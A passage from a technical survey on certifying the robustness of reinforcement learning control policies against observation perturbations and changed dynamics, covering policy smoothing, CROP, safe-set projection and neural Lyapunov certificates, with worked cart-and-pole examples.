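For a policy that chooses the action with the highest estimated value, the same bounds can prove that the choice of pushing right cannot change if the lowest possible value of pushing right exceeds the highest possible value of pushing left. Everett, Lütjens and How instead use the bounds to choose the action. Their method, CARRL, computes the lowest value that each action could have within the budget and picks the action whose lowest value is highest, as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*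 explains.

The network only estimates these values, as do the critics in M2TD3 and WocaR-RL. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that an earlier version of this approach therefore guarantees the estimate, not the true return. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, add that CARRL works only when the observation contains few numbers, which rules out camera images.

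### From one step to the whole run

If no false observation can change any action in a run, and nothing else is random, the attacked run has the same actions, states and return as the undisturbed one. This argument fails if even one step is uncertified. Suppose the bounds cover every step of a 200-step run except step 50. The adversary could change the push at that step and send the cart into states that nobody has checked. Only the return up to that point is still guaranteed.

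Guarantees on actions can also fail in states where the choice of action doesn't matter. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that a policy could tolerate a large observation error without changing its action when the ball was approaching its paddle, but only a much smaller one once the ball had left the screen. All moves are then about equally good, so a tiny error can change the action without affecting the score.

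With continuous actions, the effects of small observation errors add up. In the one-number system with $K=-4.6$, a reading that is wrong by 0.1 shifts the next state by 0.207. If every reading is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction, the shift eventually reaches 0.559, because at each step 63% of the previous shift remains and another 0.207 is added.

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, deal with this by finding a range that the state can never leave. For the one-number system, $|x|\le0.56$ is such a range, since the next state is at most $0.63\times0.56+0.207=0.5598$. A neural policy is not linear, so they split its output into a linear part and a remainder, and proceed as follows:

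1. Guess a range for the readings.
2. Bound the remainder over that range with linear relaxation.
3. Compute the largest readings that can arise if the remainder and the sensor errors are as harmful as possible at every step.
4. If these readings fit inside the guessed range, the proof is complete. Otherwise, enlarge the range and go back to step 2.

Suppose a network's push differs from $4.6y$ by at most 0.2 for all readings up to 1. Starting from rest, the state stays within $(0.207+0.45\times0.2)/0.37=0.80$, and the readings stay within 0.90. These readings are inside the assumed range of up to 1, so the bound holds for runs of any length.

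Wang, Weng and Daniel tested the method on a small network balancing a pole, with errors only in the angle sensor. For a linearized model, they proved that errors of up to about 0.074 degrees cannot tilt the pole by more than 0.7 degrees. This is 5.3 times the error that a standard robust-control argument could cover, but the faulty sensor in the first section was wrong by 2 degrees, about 27 times the certified error.

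In the same experiment, random tests again greatly underestimated the worst-case tilt. A million steps of random errors of up to 0.07 degrees never tilted the pole by more than 0.073 degrees. A sequence of errors designed to excite the system's resonance tilted it by 0.44 degrees. The true worst case for the linearized model is therefore between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees.

The proof requires a linear model and a bound on that model's error. When Wang and colleagues learned the model from simulated runs, they estimated the error by resampling the data, so that version of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The method bounds the state rather than the return, although a cart that provably stays within its limits also collects the full return.

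### Policy smoothing

Policy smoothing requires no analysis of the network. At each step, Kumar, Levine and Feizi add fresh Gaussian noise $\delta_t$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every number in the observation before the policy receives it. The adversary adds its own perturbation $\epsilon_t$ and may choose it after seeing everything that has happened so far. Only the total over the run is limited:

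$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2}\le B.$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the noisy policy achieves some goal without an attack, such as a return of at least 200. Under every permitted attack, the probability is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

A game with a single reading shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the policy succeeds whenever the noise is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which happens with probability $p$. If the adversary adds $B$ to the reading, the noise must be below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)-B$, which happens with the probability given by the formula above. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other rule that succeeds with probability $p$ without the adversary would have a larger drop in its probability of success.

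Over many steps, the adversary can react to earlier noise, so the attacked readings no longer follow a shifted normal distribution and the classical argument fails. Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula still holds. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the size of the perturbation matters in the worst case. They use this to replace any adaptive adversary, step by step, with one that applies its whole perturbation to the first number of the first reading. The single-reading case attains the bound, so nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about the task.

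In an example with invented test results, a cart-and-pole run lasts 200 steps, the noise has $\sigma=0.2$, and the noisy policy keeps the pole up to the end in 9,800 of 10,000 test runs. A standard binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.9775, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9775)=2.00$. With a budget of $B=0.1$, the guaranteed probability is $\Phi(2.00-0.1/0.2)=\Phi(1.5)=93\%$. The table shows how this probability changes with the budget if the adversary alters only the angle, measured in radians.

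| Total budget $B$ | Largest error, if used once | Constant error over 200 steps | Guaranteed chance of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.4° | 93% |
| 0.2 | 11.5° | 0.8° | 84% |
| 0.4 | 22.9° | 1.6° | 50% |
| 0.6 | 34.4° | 2.4° | 16% |

A sensor that always reads 2 degrees too high uses a budget of 0.49 over 200 steps, which leaves a guarantee of 32%. Over 500 steps it uses 0.78, and the guarantee would be only 3% even if the policy did as well without an attack as it does in the 200-step runs.

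To bound the expected return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula at every possible score and add up the results. Suppose the pole also stays up for at least 100 steps with probability 0.999. With $B=0.4$, that probability remains at least 86%, so the expected return is at least $100\times0.86+100\times0.50=136$. The full-run guarantee alone would give a lower bound of only 100.

The guarantee applies to the noisy policy, not the original one. In this example, the noise on the angle has a standard deviation of 11.5 degrees, almost as large as the 12-degree tilt that ends a run, so the policy has to learn to balance the pole with very poor readings. The guarantee also assumes that the machine behaves as it did in the test runs. If a different cart mass lowers $p$, the calculation no longer applies.

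The number of test runs also limits the guarantee. For games with graded scores, Kumar and colleagues use a sampling margin that covers all scores at once, about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 runs. A policy that succeeded in every run would then be credited with a 98.6% success rate, and its guarantee at $B=2\sigma$ would be 58%. For the cart and pole, they bound the chance of reaching each step separately. This would raise the same policy's guarantee to 87%, but it improved the guarantees for their actual policies only slightly.

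### Certified and attacked returns

Kumar and colleagues certified policies for balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and playing the video games Pong and Freeway, using 10,000 runs and 95% confidence for each. They also attacked the policies, saving the attack budget for steps where a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. On the pole-balancing task and a one-point version of Pong, the smoothed policy's certified minimum return was higher than the return an undefended policy achieved under attack.

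The attacks lowered the noisy policies' returns much less than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks weak. The formula is exact for the worst possible task, but even the strongest attack may lower returns much less on a particular task.

For example, the method gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The formula allows for tasks in which one early error ruins everything that follows, but each point in Pong starts almost afresh. To disturb all 21 points equally, an adversary needs about 4.6 times the budget it needs for one point, because the squares of the budgets add. The certificate does not account for this, and the policy cannot tolerate 4.6 times as much noise to compensate.

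### Searching all possible runs

CROP limits the adversary's perturbation at each step to $\epsilon$, rather than limiting the total. One of its two kinds of bound on the return applies the smoothing formula to percentiles. Over 500 steps the total budget is $\epsilon\sqrt{500}$, so with $\epsilon=0.05\sigma$ the median return under attack is at least the 13th percentile of the returns without an attack. With $\epsilon=0.15\sigma$ the bound falls to roughly the fourth-lowest return in 10,000 runs, and with a slightly larger $\epsilon$ those runs provide no bound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for CROP does not cover an adversary that reacts to the noise, but a theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives the same bound and covers such an adversary.

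The other bound comes from a search. CROP averages the estimated value of each action over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation. If the best action has an average value of $q_1$ and another action has $q_2$, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the adversary needs a perturbation of at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

to make the policy switch to that action. For values of 0.8 and 0.5 and $\sigma=0.1$, this is 0.042. CROP lists every action the adversary could induce in each state, follows all the resulting runs, and reports the lowest return. An uncertified step therefore adds branches to the search instead of ending the proof.

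On Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, a policy trained with RADIAL had a certified score of 2 points at a budget of 1.2 per image, with noise of $\sigma=0.75$. Changing one pixel from black to white takes a budget of 1. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.0 lowered the certified score to 1, so more noise does not always help. Across a wide range of smaller budgets, the certified score equalled the score under an actual attack, so the lower and upper bounds on the worst-case score meet and its value is known exactly. On Pong, the search gave nonzero guarantees only for small budgets.

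These results hold for one starting state in a deterministic game. The search can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and 200 steps took from a few hours to five days. On the cart and pole, Wu and colleagues searched only 10 steps. The certified policy also has to average 10,000 copies before every action, which took 2 to 9 seconds on their hardware.

The stated 95% confidence is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to each state's bound separately. The confidence that the bounds hold at all $N$ states open to attack is $0.95^N$, which is 60% for ten states and practically zero for 200. Wu and colleagues argue that $N$ is usually small, but they allow the adversary to attack at every step. Restoring 95% confidence over 200 states would widen the sampling margin only from 1.2% to 2.0% of the range of values.

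### Training for a larger guarantee

Smoothing certifies a policy after training, and some policies are easier to certify than others. In CROP's tests on Freeway, networks trained with RADIAL or with a smoothing penalty tolerated far more noise than ordinary networks and had higher certified scores.

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train directly for the guarantee. Their method, CAMP, widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, while a second network trained in the usual way keeps those values realistic. The proof still comes from policy smoothing after training, with 10,000 runs per policy. At best, CAMP doubled the certified return of policies trained only with added noise, on a cart-and-pole task with $\sigma=0.4$ and budgets from 0.2 to 1.0. Gains on Atari games were smaller. Returns under two kinds of attack were higher than the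 certified returns, which is consistent with the guarantee. Training took about twice as long on five of the six tasks.

CAMP's theory concerns errors too small to change any action, but the experiments do not meet that condition. In 10,000 cart-and-pole runs, the smallest gap between the two best actions was at most about 0.0002, so in some states almost any error could change the action. CAMP improves the bound on the whole run, which still holds when some actions change.

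A bound on the expected return can also hide rare disasters. A policy that scores 500 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest has a mean of 450, well above a policy that always scores 300. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (September 2026) instead certifies the exponential utility

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],\qquad\beta<0,$$

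where $R$ is the return. With $\beta=-0.01$, the first policy has a utility of 224 and the second 300. This utility never exceeds the mean, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the expected return.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the lowest mean return by optimization instead of applying the formula score by score. Both works replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set that contains every distribution of runs within a given statistical distance of the undisturbed distribution. This makes the problem convex and keeps the bound valid, but may loosen the bound. The 2023 method can also handle a limit on how many numbers the adversary changes, which suits a sensor with a few dead pixels.

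In the 2026 experiments, which included a machine replacement problem, risk-averse training generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large perturbation budgets. Too much risk aversion made the policies overcautious, which lowered the bounds again. This happened even when the certificate was for the ordinary mean, so a designer has to tune the training setting separately from the risk level that matters in use. As with the other smoothing methods, the guarantee covers only the noisy policy on an unchanged machine.

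### How much sensor error can a policy tolerate?

A designer may not know how inaccurate a sensor could become. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, start from the lowest acceptable return and compute the largest sensor error at which a policy is still guaranteed to achieve it. They study policies with finite memory in partially observable Markov decision processes, where the model gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The error $\delta$ is the amount by which the true probabilities may differ from the model's.

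In the previous section's example, a robot has one attempt to find the exit. Suppose its sensor identifies the room correctly 95% of the time, the robot acts on its reading, and the designer requires a success rate of 80%. An error of $\delta$ lowers the worst success rate to $0.95-\delta$, so the tolerance is 0.15. Larger problems have no such simple formula, but increasing $\delta$ can never raise the worst-case return, so the algorithm can use bisection. In this example it would reject 0.5 and 0.25, accept 0.125, reject 0.1875 and converge to 0.15. The largest value accepted so far is always a valid guarantee.

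A static adversary, such as a badly calibrated camera, makes the same kind of error throughout a run, while a dynamic adversary may vary the error with the history. Kraske and colleagues prove that a dynamic adversary needs to know only the policy's current memory state, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Analysing a static adversary is harder and can take exponential time. But a dynamic adversary can also choose a fixed error, so the tolerance calculated for it is safe for the miscalibrated camera too, though it may be too cautious.

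This method does not add noise to the policy, and its guarantee does not depend on a confidence level from sampling. It has handled problems with tens of thousands of states, but it needs a finite list of states and sensor readings, which a camera-driven neural policy does not provide. The proof assumes exact value calculations, while the implementations use close approximations. The transition probabilities must also be correct, so a sensor tolerance of 0.15 does not protect against a robot's wheels slipping more often than modeled.

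## Can training be made to produce a certificate against changed dynamics?

The certificates in the previous section assume that the machine's dynamics stay the same. If the dynamics may change, a proof has to cover every model in the uncertainty set, and adversarial training does not provide such a proof. Researchers have tried to add one by restricting the policy, by putting the certificate's conditions into the training objective, and by searching for a certificate after training. Another option is to accept a guarantee that covers most models instead of all.

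### Projecting every action onto a safe set

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, start from a certificate and let the network do anything that keeps it valid. Standard software first finds a linear controller and a function $V(x)=x^\top Px$ that decays at a chosen rate $\alpha$ under every permitted disturbance. In each state, other actions also achieve this decay, and together they form a safe set:

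$$\mathcal{C}(x)=\big\{u:\ \dot V(x)\le-\alpha V(x)\ \text{for every permitted } w\big\}.$$

The network computes an action, and a final layer replaces it with the nearest action in the safe set. This set is never empty, because it always contains the linear controller's action.

The one-number system shows how this works in discrete time. Suppose the disturbance $w$ is never larger than the state $x$, which covers any value of $A$ between 2.55 and 2.85, and that $x$ must shrink by at least 10% per step. From $x=1$, the next state is $2.7-0.45u$, plus or minus 0.15, so the action must lie between 4.33 and 7.67. The projection leaves a network output of 5 unchanged and raises an output of 3 to 4.33.

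Donti and colleagues work in continuous time. A single ReLU computes their projection if the limit on the disturbance depends only on the state, but each projection requires solving a small convex problem if the limit also depends on the action. Gradients pass through the projection in both cases, so an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can train the network with the projection in place.

The designer has to know a linear model and a limit on its error. Donti and colleagues cover three kinds of uncertainty: disturbances bounded by the size of the state and action, dynamics that are a mixture of listed linear systems, and the external disturbances of H-infinity control. They tested five systems with the first kind, and the table gives average costs for four of them, first under the original dynamics and then under disturbances chosen to do the most damage to each method.

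| System | PPO | RARL | Robust linear controller | PPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, five states | 21 → unstable | 27 → unstable | 253 → 1,009 | 33 → 2,321 |
| Cart and pole | 7.2 → 172.1 | 8.3 → 41.2 | 10.2 → 42.2 | 8.4 → 16.3 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 7.7 → 137.6 | 12.2 → 63.1 | 13.8 → 64.8 | 8.3 → 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 → unstable | 0.67 → 2.17 | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 8.91 |

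Under the original dynamics, the projected policy performed better than the robust linear controller on every system. Its performance ranged from equal to ordinary PPO's to about 60% worse. It also stayed stable throughout training, while RARL often became unstable.

The proof guarantees stability but doesn't cover performance. On the microgrid, the projected policy stayed stable under attack, but the objective it was trained to minimize was nine times as high as under the linear controller. The network also cannot extend the guarantee beyond the linear controller's. For the cart and the quadrotor, the limits on the model's error hold only near the balance point, so Donti and colleagues started every run in a small region from which the state provably stays where those limits hold.

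Urieli (2024), in *Non-Linear H∞ Robustness Guarantees for Neural Network Policies*, argues that relying on linear dynamics rules out useful actions and may fail to stabilize a nonlinear system. Urieli extends the method to dynamics that a polynomial can approximate, with an adjustable limit on the gain from disturbances. Lowering the limit increases robustness but reduces average performance. The paper presents the theory and describes the experiments as ongoing, so it is not yet known how large a problem the method can handle or how much performance it loses. The guarantee would apply to a real machine only if the permitted disturbances also covered the polynomial's approximation error.

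### Putting the condition into the training objective

Projection needs a certificate before training starts. Other methods try to learn one by penalizing violations of its conditions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adds a constraint based on the dissipation inequality to RARL and imposes it on both the policy and the adversary. The constraint is meant to stop a strong adversary from destabilizing the system during training, as happened in the linear game.

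Zhai and colleagues flew a real quadcopter with a policy trained in simulation and reported that it outperformed a PID controller, a standard industrial design. But constraining a neural network during training does not prove that the inequality holds for every state and disturbance.

Han, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, state a theorem that needs no model of the system. It uses a learned function $L$, a cost $c$ that is never negative, and constants $\eta$ and $k$. The main condition is

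$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[L(s')-L(s)\big]<\mathbb{E}_s\big[\eta\lVert w(s)\rVert-k\,c(s)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the averages run over the states that the policy visits in the long run.

A condition on the average is much weaker than a condition at every state. If $L$ falls by 1 in 99% of states and rises by 50 in the rest, it still falls by 0.49 on average. A more basic problem is that the theorem's condition cannot hold without a disturbance. In the long run the distribution of states stops changing, so the average of $L$ is the same before and after a step, and the left side of the condition is zero. The condition then requires zero to be less than minus the average cost, which is impossible. Replacing "less than" with "at most" would require the long-run cost to be zero, which is close to what the theorem is meant to prove.

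In training, Han and colleagues estimate the averages from recorded steps and automatically adjust the weight on the condition. This encourages the policy to satisfy the condition but does not prove that it does. Even so, in tests on a simulated cart and pole, the policy often kept the pole up after sudden pushes four to six times as strong as its own strongest action. Such pushes nearly always toppled the pole under the other methods. The policy also kept the pole up for most of the tested combinations of cart mass and pole length. Its total cost in those tests was slightly higher than RARL's, partly because its runs lasted longer.

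In *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues train a policy and a Lyapunov function against a learned adversary. They say the policy has a theoretical guarantee of stability, but acknowledge that a loss measured on sampled states cannot ensure that the Lyapunov conditions hold over the whole state space. They therefore keep searching for states that violate the conditions and add them to the training data. If the dynamics are unknown, they first fit a neural network to them, so even a complete search that found no violations would prove that the conditions hold only for the fitted network.

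A training loss can serve as a proof if it covers whole regions instead of single states. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) presents such a loss for barrier certificates, which are functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. If the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate check. The designer has to supply the equations of motion, which the method of Han and colleagues does not need.

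### Searching for a proof after training

Most researchers who want a proof still verify the networks after training. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, train a policy by reinforcement learning and then train a second network, $V$, alongside it. The certificate has to meet three conditions:

- $V$ is at most 1 at every starting state.
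- $V$ is at least 1.2 at every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches its goal, $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ at every step.

The system then never enters an unsafe state, and it must reach the goal because $V$ cannot fall forever. For robustness, $V$ must fall for every next state within $\delta$ of the predicted one in each coordinate. This covers any change in the dynamics that shifts each coordinate of the next state by at most $\delta$ per step.

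One way to do this is to limit how steep $V$ is. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of perturbation, a perturbation of size $\delta$ reduces the fall by at most $L\delta$, so the certificate tolerates any $\delta$ below $\varepsilon/L$. In the pendulum experiment, $\varepsilon$ was 0.005 and the slope limit $L$ works out to 4.24, which guarantees a tolerance of only 0.0012. Checking the networks directly with Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, proved an average tolerance of 0.0072 for the same method.

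When Marabou finds a violation, Wang and colleagues add nearby states to the training data and try again, for up to 12 hours. They tested a pendulum with two state variables and a spacecraft docking task with four. The table gives the average certified $\delta$ over five trials and the success rates against an adversary that tries to raise $V$ at each step.

| Training of $V$ | Pendulum, certified | Success at 0.01 | Docking, certified | Success at 0.03 |
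|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 0.0042 | 39% | 0.0086 | 41% |
| Limited slope | 0.0072 | 70% | 0.0163 | 100% |
| Extra margin for the slope | 0.0062 | 69% | 0.0154 | 100% |
| Adversarial next states | 0.0081 | 89% | 0.0124 | 51% |

The best robust method roughly doubled the certified perturbation on both tasks. The paper's headline gain of 4.6 times comes from a single pair of pendulum policies. Random perturbations of up to 0.05 never caused a failure with any method. The tests measured only success, so they do not show how much slower the robust policies were or how much more fuel they used.

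The certified perturbations are physically small. At an angle of 0.3 radians, the edge of the starting region, gravity changes the pendulum's speed by about 0.22 per step, so an error of about 4% in the gravity term would equal the best certified tolerance, 0.0081.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, prove the dissipation inequality itself for a neural policy controlling a pendulum. During training, they search for states and disturbances that violate the inequality. Afterwards they check the result with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that bounds a network's output over whole regions and subdivides them where necessary. The proof covers four state variables: the pendulum's two and the policy's two internal memory variables.

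The size of the certified region depended much more on the verifier than on training. An older method, which replaces each nonlinearity with quadratic bounds, certified an area of 0.16 (in units of angle times speed) for the initial controller. α,β-CROWN certified 8.2 for the same controller and $V$. Training both the controller and $V$ raised this to 12.5, and the whole process took 32 minutes. A search for violations found none up to an area of 13.1, so 12.5 is close to the largest area this $V$ could certify.

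The certified gain of 100 is less impressive, because under a constant disturbance at the permitted limit of 0.075, the gain bound alone would allow the angle to average 7.5 radians, more than a full turn. For disturbances this large, the useful guarantee is that the state never leaves the certified region. In a second experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues certified stability when the motor's torque may differ from the command by up to 25%, even if the error changes over time. The certified area was 8.1, and the process took almost two hours.

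*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* contains the largest robust proof among these works, for a robot arm with eight state variables. Its method subdivides a rectangle of the state space only if the bounds on it are inconclusive, which avoids the 100 million equal rectangles mentioned earlier for the cart and pole. With the smallest networks, checking that $V$ decreases took 13 seconds for the cart, about eight minutes for a quadrotor with six state variables and 9.5 hours for the arm. The designer must supply the equations of motion and a limit on the disturbance in each state.

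On the pendulum, the policy trained with this method used about 28% less control effort than a standard linear controller, and its certified region covered 72% to 75% of the state space, compared with 23% for the linear controller. The guarantee is only that the state ends up close to the balance point, because the disturbance never stops.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space into regions during training, which makes the trained networks easier to verify. On a planar quadrotor, verification was more than 11 times faster than with the previous best method, and the certified region was 164 times as large.

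These systems are much smaller than the simulated Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers. Solving the worst-case game exactly is also feasible only for small systems. Lee and Lee describe such games as intractable beyond low-dimensional systems, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*, put the limit for accurate solutions at six dimensions. Hu and colleagues use exact solutions of small games to generate disturbances for training. In a pursuit game with four state variables, the trained critic's estimates closely matched the exact solution, but the proof applies to the controller derived from that solution, not to the trained network. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, they had to compute the disturbances from only part of the state.

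### Certificates for most models

If a designer cannot prove anything about all models at once, they can sample models at random and try to certify the policy on each one. If the policy has a certificate on all 299 sampled carts, we can be 95% confident that it has one on at least 99% of carts, by the same calculation as for test runs. Each proof covers every permitted disturbance on its cart, so the statistical uncertainty comes only from sampling the carts.

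The designer needs a distribution over models and a fast verifier. Checking 299 carts at 13 seconds each would take a little over an hour. Checking 299 robot arms at 9.5 hours each would take about four months, not counting the time to train a certificate for each. Verification is easier for finite models that a solver can analyse exactly, such as the drone model with 900 uncertain parameters. The policy doesn't change, so it loses no performance, but up to 1% of the carts may have no guarantee.

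An operator with only one machine may care more about whether the proof applies to that machine. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* describes how to use a bound on the model's error derived from data, which holds with, say, 95% confidence. The certificate then holds with the same confidence, provided the bound is valid at every state in the region at once.

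Some researchers measure how often a learned certificate's condition holds. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) reports the share of states on perturbed runs where the learned $V$ decreases fast enough. A high share is useful evidence, but it bounds the return only when combined with a limit on the damage in the remaining states.

### What a certificate is worth if the model is wrong

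All these proofs are about a model, and the real machine may differ from it. In the one-number system, the safe set allows the policy $u=4.33x$, which has a certificate for every $A$ between 2.55 and 2.85. If $A$ is 3.0, the state grows by 5% per step under this policy, while the H-infinity policy from the earlier section would still shrink it by 47%. Projection can therefore make a policy more fragile outside the certified set, because training may remove a safety margin that the linear controller had but nobody had proved.

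The usual reply is that a certificate states its assumptions. This helps in our example because the operator can check the assumption while the system runs, by calculating after each step what disturbance would explain the observed motion. If $A$ is 3.0, that disturbance is twice the size of the state, while the certificate allows one no larger than the state. A single accurate measurement is enough to show that the guarantee no longer applies, although the operator still needs a safe way to respond.

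The objection also applies to parameter sweeps, since a simulator is a model too. For the same model and the same range of parameters, a certificate is stronger evidence than a sweep because it also covers the values between the test points. In practice the ranges are rarely the same, and none of the neural certificates described here covers a range close to the elevenfold range of cart masses in RRLS. A wide sweep may reveal more about a poorly understood machine than a proof for a narrow range.

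A certificate against changed dynamics depends on assumptions that may be false. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* states that its guarantee is exactly as strong as the limit on the model's error, and treats finding that limit as a separate problem. A designer can also choose the wrong kind of error. In *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, changing the pendulum's physical parameters destabilized it more than the perturbations used in training did. An engineer can weigh a cart or measure a motor's strength on a test bench, and a certificate that covers the measured range is useful. The effects of worn gears or an uneven floor are much harder to limit reliably, and without a reliable limit the proof may not apply to the machine.
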